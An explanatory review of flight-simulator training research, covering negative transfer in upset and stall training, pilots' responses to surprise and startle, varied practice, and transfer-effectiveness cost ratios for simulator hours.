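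The captain added power but pulled back on the control column with 37 pounds of force, and the wing stalled. The stick pusher, which moves the column forward to bring the nose down, activated three times. The captain pulled against it with 41 pounds of force, then 90, then 160.

The NTSB found that the captain's inputs were "inconsistent with his training" and more like the result of startle and confusion. It did not conclude that he was trying to hold height as if he were back in a simulator test, though his reaction looks like an exaggerated attempt to do so. He had also failed several flight tests during his career, and both pilots were probably tired.

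The stronger criticism of the training concerns what it left out. The NTSB found that it did not fully prepare the crew for an unexpected stall, that it did not cover recovery from a full stall, and that pilots needed to learn what a stick pusher does. On that reading, the crew's stall practice produced too little positive transfer rather than negative transfer.

The NTSB identified one possible source of negative training at Colgan. The airline showed pilots a NASA video about tailplane stalls, in which ice causes the small wing at the back of the aircraft to stall. Pilots recover from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls, the opposite of what they should do in an ordinary stall. There was no evidence that this aircraft type was prone to tailplane stalls, so the video might have prepared pilots for the wrong emergency. But the NTSB thought it unlikely that the captain was deliberately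 attempting a tailplane recovery.

### Simulators beyond the stall

Airlines couldn't simply extend the old exercise into a full stall, because most simulators did not behave like the aircraft beyond the point of maximum lift. Engineers build a simulator's flight model from measurements of the real aircraft, and manufacturers often have too few from beyond the stall. David McKenney, an airline captain who had helped lead the FAA and industry group, said in 2010 that simulators were suitable for training up to the stall warning, and up to the stick pusher if someone had checked its force.

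The recovery procedure changed first. Airbus, Boeing and three other manufacturers agreed on one sequence for all their aircraft:

1. Disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle.
2. Lower the nose until the aircraft is out of the stall.
3. Level the wings.
4. Adjust the thrust as needed.
5. Retract the speed brakes and return to the intended path.

After the Colgan crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to require practice in full, unexpected stalls, including stalls in which the autopilot disconnects, and to set minimum standards for the simulators. Congress then passed a law that led to mandatory stall and upset training for airline pilots by March 2019. Ranaudo (2018), in *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming*, explains that a test pilot who has stalled the real aircraft, or a similar one, has to evaluate the simulator's stall model. In stall training, airlines can use simulators without an approved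 model only to practice the approach to a stall.

Where flight data are missing, engineers can model a typical stall for that kind of aircraft using wind-tunnel results, calculations and expert opinion. Pilots who tried these models disagreed about details such as the shaking and the roll, but they accepted the approach. It seems a reasonable compromise, because pilots should lower the nose at any stage of a stall, so an inaccurate roll matters less than a model that wrongly lets them recover while still pulling back.

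### Testing simulator-trained pilots in the air

Upset training in simulators has helped pilots in real aircraft, but not enough to make them proficient. *Topsy Turvy* (Werfelman, 2009) describes an experiment that Richard Leland and colleagues ran for the FAA. The pilots were university students who were qualified to fly on instruments but had never flown aerobatics. One group trained in a simulator mounted on a centrifuge to produce sustained forces, another used Microsoft Flight Simulator on a desktop computer, and a third had no upset training. All of them then tried to recover a real aerobatic aeroplane from four upsets while losing as little height as possible.

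| Upset | Centrifuge simulator | Desktop simulator | No training | Best result in safety pilots' training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 600 ft | 565 ft | 728 ft | 220 ft |
| Nose high, upright | 213 ft | 331 ft | 340 ft | gained 50 ft |
| Nose low, inverted | 885 ft | 949 ft | 1,069 ft | 350 ft |
| Nose high, inverted | 368 ft | 382 ft | 465 ft | gained 30 ft |

Both trained groups lost less height on average than the untrained group in every upset, so there is no sign of negative transfer overall. But they lost far more than the safety pilots did at their best. The expensive centrifuge had a smaller advantage over the desktop program than Leland and colleagues expected. Motion sickness had limited the training time. Height loss is an incomplete measure, because a pilot can save height by pulling hard enough to risk another stall or damage the aircraft.

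Ranaudo describes a second experiment, by NASA and the company Calspan, with test pilots and airline pilots. Half began in a ground simulator and half in a Learjet whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. Both groups worked through 13 tasks, including recoveries and control failures. Ground practice helped pilots when they first met upsets in the air, but it did not bring them up to a satisfactory standard on its own, while training in the Learjet did.

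The Learjet could expose problems caused by missing forces, but not errors in the simulated aircraft's handling, because both machines used essentially the same flight model. If a bad habit had worked in that model, pilots could have carried it into the Learjet and still done well.

Airbus avoided this problem in a very small trial. Four instructor pilots had half an hour of classroom teaching and three hours in an A320 simulator, where they all recovered from stalls. They then stalled a real A320. One stalled it again during the recovery, and some didn't recognise the shaking that precedes a stall at high altitude. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the simulator helped, but it did reveal a cue that the simulator training hadn't taught.

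### A screening procedure

Designers should start by listing every point where the practice departs from the aircraft, including the software, the instructor's script, the feel of the controls, the missing forces and the marking scheme. American's engineers had monitored the angle of attack and sideslip in their exercise and were satisfied that both stayed within the flight model's valid data. The faults were in the story about a 747, the blocked controls and the pedals that moved too far at high speed.

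For each departure, the designer then works out which response succeeds in practice and compares it with the response that the aircraft needs.

| Exercise | Departure from the aircraft | Response that practice may reward | Response needed in the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake turbulence | Controls have no effect at first | Full wheel and full rudder | Small wheel correction |
| Approach to a stall | Practice ends early, and examiners mark height loss | Add power and hold the nose up | Lower the nose and accept the height loss |
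| Recovery from a dive | Pilot feels no extra weight | Pull as hard as possible | Pull firmly, within the aircraft's limits |

It is worth trying the wrong response on purpose, as the six pilots did in American's simulator. If the wrong response works as well as the right one, trainees have no reason to avoid it. If it scores higher, the exercise needs to change before anyone else uses it.

The best remedy is to remove the fault from the training. After the crash, American's instructors put the simulator directly into an upset, froze it, discussed the situation, and then let the pilot recover. They no longer blamed the upset on a heavy jet. The NTSB suggested that a simpler device may also be safer, since a plain computer display can explain an upset without giving pilots false sensations. The agency found similar faults in other airlines' courses.

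Some simulator faults will remain, and instructors should tell trainees exactly what they are, because a general warning that the simulator isn't perfect is too vague to help. A pilot needs to know, for example, that a full push on the rudder pedal would have thrown the real aircraft sideways. A pilot who has been told this may still forget it in an emergency and do what worked in the simulator.

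Instructors therefore need to test directly for the wrong response. They could give pilots a mild, unannounced wake encounter in a simulator with working controls, and record whether anyone uses full rudder or reverses it. If pilots who have taken the upset course do so more often than similar pilots who haven't, the course is probably doing harm. The test simulator might share the original fault, so airlines should also look for the response in recordings from ordinary flights and ask crews to report it. The captain who saw the first officer pump the pedals in 1997 told him to be less aggressive, but never reported it to the airline.

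## Training for unexpected events

Trainees can learn the right response and still fail to use it when an emergency happens without warning. In 2013 the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a test of this on 18 working pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched the ones they had practised. When the same emergencies occurred in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

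The three emergencies were a stall, an engine failure and low-level wind shear (a sudden change of wind near the ground). *Startle & Surprise Intervention Training* (Van Middelaar, 2018) reports that the pilots' responses to the routine versions hardly varied. In the unexpected versions, most pilots misidentified the problem, made mistakes in the procedure or became confused. Geven attributed this to routine drills, which never make pilots practise recognising an emergency in its many forms.

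### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang. Within about a tenth of a second, people blink, raise their shoulders and bend their elbows. If the threat persists, their heart rate and blood pressure rise as part of a wider stress response. Van Middelaar cites findings that a startle can interrupt simple movements for up to three seconds, and that an intense one can impair responses for up to 30 seconds.

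Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. Lightning in a forecast thunderstorm can startle a pilot without surprising them much, while a display that silently goes black is surprising but rarely startling. An autopilot that suddenly switches itself off can both startle and surprise, according to Inside Science.

*Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019) explains the effects of surprise using the idea of a frame, a person's stored understanding of a kind of situation, including how it usually develops, what to expect and what to do. Pilots use frames to know where to look and to respond without much thought. When something doesn't fit, the pilot has to adjust or replace the frame, which Landman calls reframing. This takes effort because the pilot has to search the instruments and test possible explanations. Stress makes reframing harder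 by drawing attention to whatever is most noticeable and filling the working memory needed for reasoning. A pilot who can't reframe may stay confused or settle on another wrong explanation.

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, then mostly kept pulling, although he needed to lower the nose to recover. The crew never recognised the stall. They had about 35,000 feet to recover, but the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board (CAE, *Surprise & Startle*, 2023).

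Landman's account fits this accident, but almost any mistake can look like a wrong frame in hindsight. Two of Landman's experiments, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft, provide better evidence. The researchers misled people about which way the aircraft was banked and then asked them to level it. Some misread the instrument that shows the bank and steered the wrong way. They responded too quickly for being overwhelmed to explain the mistake, so the false expectation is the more likely cause.

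More recent evidence suggests that startle may slow thinking more than surprise does. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 pilots fly eight simulated scenarios while sorting spoken numbers into odd and even. Pilots who reported more startle sorted the numbers more slowly, but surprise had no significant link with sorting speed. This is evidence against the idea that reframing uses up working memory, though perhaps only weakly, because three of the six unusual events required no action and pilots could put off working out what had happened.

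### The same stall with and without warning

Casner and colleagues changed the circumstances of the emergencies as well as the warning, so the unexpected versions may have been harder even with a warning. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice.

The pilots first practised recovering from eight upsets and stalls. They then flew two test runs, in an order that varied between pilots. In both, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. In one run, the pilots knew that a stall would come as they crossed a landmark. Before the other, the researchers led them to believe that the stall exercises were over and that a study of false sensations had begun. Just before the stall, the researchers asked them to look down at a scale and rate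 how sick they felt.

| Recovery step | Pilots who met the standard, stall expected | Pilots who met the standard, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before levelling the wings | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose low enough for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

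Fourteen pilots met fewer of these standards when the stall was unexpected, and none met more. The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.4 when they expected the stall, but their anxiety was not significantly higher. It seems that surprise can disrupt a procedure without making pilots much more anxious.

Distraction may explain part of the difference, though. The pilots were looking away when the unexpected stall began, and on average they reacted about two seconds later. One wing dropped if nobody stopped the stall, so some pilots may have looked up to find the plane banked more steeply, which would have tempted them to level the wings first. The pilots thought the distraction was realistic.

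All the pilots recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Many had failed to meet the standards even when they expected the stall, so the short practice had not made them proficient. More thorough training might have made their skills resistant to surprise.

### Predictable and varied practice

In an experiment published in 2018, Landman and others tested whether a different kind of practice would help. Twenty airline pilots learned to handle engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each flew 14 practice runs, totaling about half an hour of simulated flight.

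Ten pilots had predictable training. The instructor told them what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each type of failure several times before starting the next. The other ten faced failures in a mixed order, with variations in timing, wind and the side affected. Their runs came in pairs, and before the first run of each pair they knew only that something would go wrong. After that run, the instructor explained the failure, and they flew a second version of it.

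The test took place at a different simulated airport with a crosswind. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. When one engine pulls harder than the other, this aircraft rolls and turns towards the weaker side, and below about 80 knots the controls can't fully correct this. Adding power makes the problem worse. The pilots had to work out for themselves that they should land fast, or descend steeply with little power, because neither group had practised such a landing.

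| Result in the unexpected test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle setting on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |

A difference this large in successful landings would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002). As in Shea and Morgan's study of arm movements, the group that did better in the test had done worse in practice, where it took longer to identify some of the failures.

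The researchers also gave both groups two control tests. In one, the airspeed indicator unexpectedly began to read too low. The varied group identified the fault after 118 seconds on average and the predictable group after 136, a difference that was not significant. The groups also rated their surprise and startle about equally. In the other, both groups knew that the rudder would jam, and they used the controls similarly when landing.

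These results make it less likely that the varied group was more skilled or more used to surprises. The training seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, knowledge they could apply to a new problem, but there is no clear sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. With ten pilots in each group, though, the control tests could have missed a moderate difference.

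The experiment can't show which change helped most, because the order, the details of the failures and the advance information all differed between the groups. Three pilots in the varied group had also lost roll control during practice, so they had already met part of the problem, but the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded. Assignment to groups was not fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots to balance experience.

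Both of Landman's experiments tested pilots in the same simulator they had just practised in, so the results don't show how well the skills would carry over to an aircraft or last until the next year.

### Pausing the simulator or flying into the stall

Instructors also have to decide how an emergency should begin. Some training experts worry that pilots who deliberately fly a simulator through a series of alarms into a stall will learn to ignore alarms in an aircraft. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training*, tested this with 40 airline pilots. Half slowed the simulated aircraft until a warning or stall occurred, then recovered. The others started with the simulator paused and the simulated aircraft already stalled or about to give a warning. They could study the instruments first, but had to respond as soon as the simulator started. Neither group's training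 included surprises.

Both groups became better at recovering from an announced stall. Landman and colleagues later tested them with an unannounced stall, a terrain warning and a false stall alarm, and found no significant differences in how quickly or how well the groups responded. Flying through the alarms had apparently not taught pilots to ignore them, although the study could have missed a modest effect.

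The pilots who had flown into the stalls did feel more hurried in some of the surprise tests. Compared with a test before training, their ratings of time pressure rose by 20 points out of 100 in the unannounced stall and by 17 after the warning of high ground. The other group's ratings did not rise significantly. Landman and colleagues suggest that pilots who had always set the pace in training were less ready for an event they couldn't control. But they analysed many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they attributed some small differences in handling to chance. The result for time pressure may also be due to chance.

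However, the pilots who had flown into the stalls may have become slightly better at recognising one. Four pilots from the paused group, and none from the other, mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall. Landman and colleagues recommend using both methods, which is sensible because flying into a stall lets pilots watch it develop and the paused method makes them act at once.

### Short coping routines

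Because varied practice may help only with related problems, some researchers and airlines have tried teaching pilots a short routine for any surprise. For the European study *Startle Effect Management*, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and KLM trained 40 pilots in such a routine. The pilots became better at collecting information after an unexpected event. Reframing requires this skill, but better information doesn't guarantee a safe landing. Classroom teaching worked better when simulator coaching followed it, and NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the training to stay effective.

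Landman describes a test of COOL, a four-step checklist in which pilots take a moment to relax, call out the basic flight readings, outline the problem and make a plan. Twelve pilots trained with the checklist and twelve without it, and all then flew four surprising scenarios. In each emergency, the pilots trained with the checklist responded worse at first, apparently because they tended to start it too soon, but planned better later on.

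Van Middelaar seems to describe the same experiment but reports no significant difference in the response to the first disturbance, and a better response to a second one in some scenarios. The two accounts differ on whether the checklist did any harm at the start. Both suggest that pilots should get the aircraft under control before using the checklist.

Pilots may not use a routine if they see little point in it. One airline taught its pilots to turn their heads slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. Very few did so in the simulator scenario that followed, and the pilots rated the method poorly. Landman thinks instructors need to explain the purpose of such a routine thoroughly and have pilots practice it.

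Flight Safety Foundation describes a more encouraging trial, in which a researcher named Gillen tested brief training for startling events. In a low-altitude scenario, ten trained crews averaged 3.70 and ten untrained crews averaged 2.60. The FAA's standard for airline pilots fell between the two scores. Gillen called the event a startle, but it built up slowly, so it was closer to a surprise.

### Can instructors schedule a surprise?

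Pilots in a simulator know that something will probably go wrong and that they can't be hurt. Bürki-Cohen, in *Technical Challenges of Upset Recovery Training*, calls this the "simulator mindset" and accepts that perhaps no simulator can fully reproduce the reactions of a crew in danger. Responses also tend to be slower in real flight. In Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, the engineer David Woods says a response that takes 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in an aircraft.

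Researchers can reduce how much pilots anticipate events in a simulator. Landman's false story about a new phase of the experiment worked well, and Chen and colleagues included two uneventful flights and some extra number tasks so that pilots couldn't tell when an event was coming. But deception works less well when repeated, because crews learn to doubt what the instructor tells them and warn their colleagues.

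The objection is much stronger against tests than against training. A pilot who handles a surprise well in a simulator may still do worse in the air, so a good test result is weak evidence of readiness. Varied practice, however, doesn't depend on startling anyone. In the 2018 experiment, the varied group knew that every practice run would include a malfunction but had to work out what it was, and that seems to have been enough to help them later.

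### Building varied practice

To vary practice, the designer chooses one skill to keep constant and then changes the events that require it. In stall recovery, the constant skill is lowering the nose until the wing is no longer stalled.

| What to change | Examples for stall recovery |
|---|---|
| Cause | A gust, ice on the wings, or speed that falls unnoticed while the autopilot is on |
| Timing | During a climb, at high altitude, or on the approach to landing |
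| Context | At night, in a crosswind, or during a radio call |

The designer should choose only variations in which lowering the nose remains the right response and the simulator's stall behaviour is accurate enough.

Exercises should also include events that resemble a stall but need a different response, such as a false alarm or the shaking caused by excessive speed. If every alarm in training means a stall, pilots can respond correctly without checking whether the aircraft has stalled. For the same reason, some flights should have no failure.

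Instructors can easily copy the paired runs in the 2018 experiment. They say little before the first run, explain the failure afterwards, and change the details for the second. Beginners may need predictable practice first, so they know the procedure before they have to decide when to use it. Bürki-Cohen suggests that error-free drills may suit teaching automatic responses, while trial and error suits teaching decisions. Nobody has established when it is best to move on from predictable practice or how much variation is best.

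Ordinary work should continue during a simulated emergency. Bürki-Cohen recommends realistic radio traffic, including calls to other aircraft, because instructors often wait politely for the crew to finish a task before speaking. She also advises against freezing the simulator unless essential, so instructors should save most of their explanations for the end of a run.

The course designer should keep at least one combination of an event's cause, timing and context out of practice and use it as a test. If trainees succeed only in the versions they have practised, the course needs more variety or a better explanation of the principle behind the skill. The designer will need to replace the test regularly, before crews start describing it to each other.

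## Measuring how much real practice a simulator saves

Schools and air forces that buy simulators want to know how much flying they will save and whether that justifies the price. In *Simulator Cockpit Motion and the Transfer of Initial Flight Training*, Jacobs (1976) found that about seven hours in a simulator cut the time beginners then needed in the aircraft by roughly a third. At typical prices, though, the simulator hours cost more than the flying they saved.

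### Cumulative and incremental ratios

Percent transfer, the saving as a share of the control group's time, doesn't reflect how many simulator hours produced it, so cost studies use the transfer effectiveness ratio. If control students need *Y*c hours in the aircraft, and students who first spend *x* hours in the simulator need *Y*x, then

transfer effectiveness ratio = (*Y*c − *Y*x) / *x*.

Payne (1982) gives an example in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*. If five hours in the simulator cut the time needed in the aircraft from ten hours to five, percent transfer is 50 and the ratio of aircraft hours saved to simulator hours is 1.0. If the same saving took 20 simulator hours, percent transfer would still be 50 but the ratio would be 0.25. Some reports print the inverse of this ratio, so a smaller number means a better simulator.

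This ratio is also called cumulative, because it averages the saving over all the simulator hours. A school deciding whether to add more hours needs to know what the extra ones will save. If students need *Y*a hours in the aircraft after *a* simulator hours, and *Y*b after a larger number *b*, then

incremental transfer effectiveness ratio = (*Y*a − *Y*b) / (*b* − *a*).

### The break-even point for a ground trainer

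Povenmire and Roscoe could calculate both ratios because their four groups of beginners had different amounts of time in the ground trainer. An hour in the trainer cost $16 and an hour in the aircraft cost $22, each including $8 for the instructor. The last column below applies those prices to each group's average hours.

| Trainer hours | Aircraft hours to pass | Hours saved | Cumulative ratio | Incremental ratio | Cost per student |
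|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – | $999 |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 | $934 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 | $962 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

The first three trainer hours saved 5.16 hours in the aircraft, or 1.72 per trainer hour. The next four saved only 1.64 hours (0.41 each), and the last four saved 0.69 (0.17 each). A trainer hour can save more than an hour of flying because the student spends more of it practicing. For example, a student might manage 30 landings an hour in a simulator but only six in an aircraft.

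Another trainer hour pays for itself if it saves at least 16/22, or 0.73, of an hour in the aircraft. On the curve Povenmire and Roscoe drew through their results, the aircraft time saved by each additional trainer hour fell to this level between the fourth and fifth hours.

A school that looked only at the total flight time saved would choose 11 trainer hours, although that costs slightly more than using no trainer. But the differences in cost are small, so a school short of aircraft could reasonably go past the break-even point.

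### How reliable the break-even point is

The experiment provides much better evidence for the first three trainer hours than for the rest. Judging by the spread within the groups, the last saving of 0.69 hours has a margin of error of about four hours either way, so the last four trainer hours could have been worthless or well worth their price. Estimates based on students' successive check scores gave similar incremental ratios of 1.53, 0.41 and 0.24, though those scores showed no significant differences between the groups. The benefit plausibly shrinks with each added hour, but the break-even point is little more than a guess.

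The averages also cover only the students who passed. Trainer practice made almost no difference to the overall pass rate, but the rate was 93 percent with three trainer hours, 64 percent with seven and 59 percent with eleven. Povenmire and Roscoe reported that chance would produce such differences almost half the time, though a standard chi-square test on their counts gives a probability nearer one in five. The differences may be due to chance, but they could still distort the incremental ratios, which compare neighbouring groups. The three-hour group's average includes nearly all its slow learners, while the averages for the other two trainer groups leave out more than a third of their students, probably including many of the slowest. If so, the ratios make the later trainer hours look more useful than they were.

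Three students in the control group also had a large effect on the result. The course normally ended after 50 hours of flying and trainer time combined, but Povenmire and Roscoe let these three fly for between 50.8 and 53.7 hours, and they all passed. Without them, the control average would fall to 43.7 hours, and the first three trainer hours would appear to save 3.4 hours instead of 5.2. Including them was fair because leaving out only the slowest control students would bias the comparison against the trainer.

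The ratio also depends on how instructors use the trainer. In the 1969 experiment, when the instructors were enthusiastic about the machines, 11 hours in the trainer had a ratio of 1.00, compared with 0.65 on the comparable measure in the later experiment. At the same prices, the trainer would save money at the first ratio but lose money at the second. Timing may have contributed to the difference, because instructors in the later experiment tended to fly in the good autumn weather and save the trainer for winter, when many students had already finished most of their flying with an instructor.

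A cheap device can also be better value than one that teaches more. In *Synthetic Flight Training Revisited*, Williges, Roscoe and Williges (1972) compared the 1969 results with those for a Second World War trainer. Eleven hours in the older machine saved nine hours of flying, a ratio of 0.82, but the machine cost only $10 an hour. Each dollar spent on it saved $1.80 of flying, compared with $1.38 for the newer trainer.

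### Real transfer at too high a price

Jacobs's experiment shows how a simulator can teach well and still cost more than it saves. He trained four groups of nine beginners in a course that took 387 minutes in the aircraft without a simulator. One group first spent 442 minutes in a simulator with realistic motion and then needed 139 fewer minutes in the aircraft, a saving of 0.31 aircraft minutes per simulator minute. A group whose simulator didn't move saved 132 aircraft minutes, or 0.30 per simulator minute. A third group, whose simulator tilted in random directions, saved 0.25 aircraft minutes per simulator minute.

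An hour in the aircraft cost about $28, compared with $10.60 in a typical trainer without motion and $15.30 in one with it. To break even, each hour in the trainers therefore had to save at least 0.38 and 0.55 aircraft hours, respectively, and both fell well short.

Jacobs warned against rejecting simulators on this evidence. To compare the types of motion fairly, he had given every student the same simulator lessons, with enough practice for the weakest, and had not let instructors adapt the lessons. The most able students probably kept practising long after it had stopped helping them. Jacobs suggested that an hour or two of simulator training might have been economical, but he based that estimate on a hypothetical curve because he had not tested shorter training.

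### Military savings

Simulators are much easier to justify when the aircraft is expensive to fly. Orlansky and String (1977), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Flight Simulators for Military Training*, found that a simulator typically cost 12 percent as much per hour to operate as its aircraft. At that rate, an hour in the simulator covers its operating cost if it saves about seven minutes of flying. Jacobs's ratios, which meant a loss for a light aircraft, would mean a large saving for a military jet. These operating costs exclude the price of the simulator and the crew's pay.

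Orlansky and String gathered transfer results from reports issued between 1967 and 1977. The transfer effectiveness ratios ranged from −0.4 to 1.9, with a median of 0.45, and percent transfer ranged from −11 to 90, with a median of 31. The studies differed so much in their simulators, tasks, pilots and teaching that Orlansky and String could not explain the spread. A buyer therefore can't assume a new simulator will perform near the median.

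A later paper by Orlansky, String and Chatelier, *The Cost-Effectiveness of Military Training*, gave a median ratio of 0.48 from 34 results, and a simulator operating cost of 8 percent of the aircraft's. A ratio of 0.48 means that an hour in the simulator saves 29 minutes of flying. The share of flying saved depends on how many hours the pilot spends in the simulator, so the paper's conclusion that simulators save about half the time pilots need in the aircraft misreads the ratio.

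Orlansky and String also calculated how quickly the savings covered the purchase price. A simulator for the Navy's P-3C patrol aircraft cost $4.2 million and saved $2.5 million a year, so it paid for itself in 1.7 years. An airline recovered its costs in just over eight months. However, these programmes had also improved their teaching while introducing new simulators, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

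The evidence is also thinnest where the armed forces could save most. Most of the studies looked at beginners, whose training accounted for about 10 percent of the cost of military flying. About 80 percent was spent on experienced pilots who were learning a new aircraft or keeping up their combat skills.

Cross, in *Training Effectiveness Assessment*, used the Army's prices for the Black Hawk helicopter to show how an instructor could choose the number of simulator hours. An hour cost $338 in the simulator and $1,424 in the aircraft, so an extra simulator hour saves money only if it replaces more than about 0.24 aircraft hours, the break-even ratio. With invented but realistic training results, the total cost was lowest at 15 simulator hours but changed little between 10 and 25. If real results follow a similar curve, a school doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

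### Ratios for separate tasks

A single ratio for a whole course can hide large differences between tasks. In *Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots*, Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty (2006) calculated a separate ratio for each of 34 tasks, counting attempts instead of hours. Twenty beginners practised every task to the required standard in a trainer before trying it in the aircraft, while another 18 trained only in the aircraft. The trainer had a real Cessna cockpit and a 220-degree view, but no motion.

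| Task | Attempts in aircraft without trainer | Attempts in aircraft after trainer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying the circuit around the runway | 11.7 | 4.0 | 2.19 |
| Normal landing | 20.8 | 5.1 | 2.10 |
| Starting the engine | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| Recovering from a stall with power on | 6.4 | 3.1 | 0.34 |
| Landing on a short runway | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.27 |
| Descending by instruments alone | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.05 |
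| Diverting to another airport | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.02 |

The ratio was positive for 33 tasks, and the trained group needed significantly fewer attempts on 18 of those. The one negative result was too small to suggest harm. Macchiarella and colleagues replaced missing values, almost 10 percent of the data, with group averages, which makes the students look more alike than they were.

Learning a task in fewer attempts doesn't always save money. A student has to start the engine on every flight, so learning to do it in fewer attempts doesn't shorten the course. But instructors may schedule whole flights for landing practice, so learning to land in fewer attempts could shorten it.

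*Training Effectiveness of the CH-47 Flight Simulator* (Holman, 1979) reports ratios for 24 manoeuvres in an Army transport helicopter. The simulator was effective for all except those in which the pilot has to watch the ground closely from very low altitude, such as hovering. A school with that simulator should teach hovering in the helicopter.

Desktop trainers can be worthwhile even with low ratios because they cost little. In the Illinois instrument lessons, 2.7 attempts on the computer saved three quarters of an attempt in the aircraft, a ratio of 0.28. Somerville and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment can't provide a ratio because none of the students later flew an aircraft.

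### What the ratio misses

A good average can hide harm. Cross describes a test in which 15 highly experienced instructors flew emergency landings in a simulator of the AH-1 attack helicopter. One exercise was the autorotation, in which the pilot descends without engine power while air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. Most of the instructors did this very well in the helicopter, but on their first attempt in the simulator, none of the 15 scored above 1 on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant a crash or another clearly unacceptable result.

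All 15 complained that the picture blurred near the ground, and most said the controls responded unrealistically. The test did not show that the simulator taught bad habits, but Cross was right to worry about negative transfer. If students learned many other manoeuvres well in the same simulator, an overall ratio could look excellent while their autorotations got worse.

Some of the most valuable simulator training can't be measured by the ratio of flying hours saved to simulator hours. No instructor will shut down both engines of a helicopter or disable its tail rotor to test a student, so teaching these emergencies in a simulator saves no flying. Anyone who buys simulators only to save flying hours will undervalue this use.

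The ratio also depends on what the final test covers. Povenmire and Roscoe used a scale that covered ten ordinary manoeuvres. A student could have met its standard despite a habit of pushing the rudder pedals to their limits in wake turbulence, as the first officer of Flight 587 did, and the hours saved would have been the same.

The ratio also doesn't measure how long the skill lasts. Two students can reach the standard on the same day and forget at different rates, especially if one has had much less practice in the aircraft. Williges and colleagues found that most simulator studies had not tested retention. One exception retested people after four months, but only in the trainer.

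Flying hours can have benefits beyond the skills taught in the course. Military flights, for example, give practice to mechanics, supply crews and controllers. Orlansky and String found no systematic attempt to measure how replacing flights with simulator sessions would affect a force's combat readiness. A licensing authority faces a similar problem when it decides how many simulator hours to accept in place of flying.

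### Running the experiment

Payne lists 11 steps for a transfer study, and Cross adds cheaper tests to do first. Payne's advice is meant to show the most transfer a simulator can produce. A school that wants to know how much real practice a simulator will save in ordinary use should keep its normal timetable and teaching, as Povenmire and Roscoe largely did. The following procedure combines Payne's and Cross's advice with lessons from the studies above.

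1. Decide what the result is for. Two groups are enough to show whether a simulator saves time, but choosing the number of hours takes several groups with different amounts of practice, some on each side of the expected break-even point.
2. List the manoeuvres and set a measurable standard for each. Remove those that are too dangerous to test in the aircraft, and assess them separately.
3. Ask experienced pilots who have never used the simulator to fly it. If they do badly, find out why and fix it before paying for a full study. This check won't reveal a simulator that is too easy.
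4. Have a few beginners practise in the simulator to see how quickly they learn each manoeuvre. In the AH-1 simulator, experienced pilots showed no measurable learning on three of 15 manoeuvres in ten attempts. Leave such manoeuvres out of the simulator lessons.
5. Recruit enough students and assign them at random. With the spread that Povenmire and Roscoe found, it would take about 130 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1.64 hours, the saving from the fourth to the seventh trainer hour.
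6. Share the instructors evenly between the groups, and have each student keep the same instructor in the simulator and the aircraft. Examiners should not know who has used the simulator, and nobody should teach during a test.
7. Rehearse the whole procedure with a few students, including the scoring and the schedule.
8. In the aircraft, record when each student reaches the standard on each manoeuvre. Note separately the time that goes on refuelling, travelling to the practice area and repeating manoeuvres the student has already mastered.
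9. Report what happened to every student, including those who failed or left. Give ratios for each manoeuvre as well as for the course, with margins of error, before comparing them with hourly costs.
10. Test both groups again in the aircraft some months later, and include situations that the first test left out.

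## Deciding how much simulator time counts towards a licence

Licensing authorities usually set a minimum number of flying hours for each licence and limit how many of those hours a student can replace with simulator time. An authority that overrates simulators may license pilots who have flown too little, whereas a flying school that makes the same mistake loses money. An authority that underrates simulators makes students pay for flying they don't need.

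### The American limits

The US limits appear in *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* and neighbouring sections of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, and in the FAA's *§ 61.129 Aeronautical experience* (2025). The last column covers specialised training centres that the FAA certifies under a separate set of rules, Part 142.

| Certificate or rating | Hours required | Simulator hours that count | At a Part 142 centre |
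|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot | 40 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Instrument rating | 40 on instruments | 20 | 30 |
| Commercial pilot | 250 | 50 | 100 |
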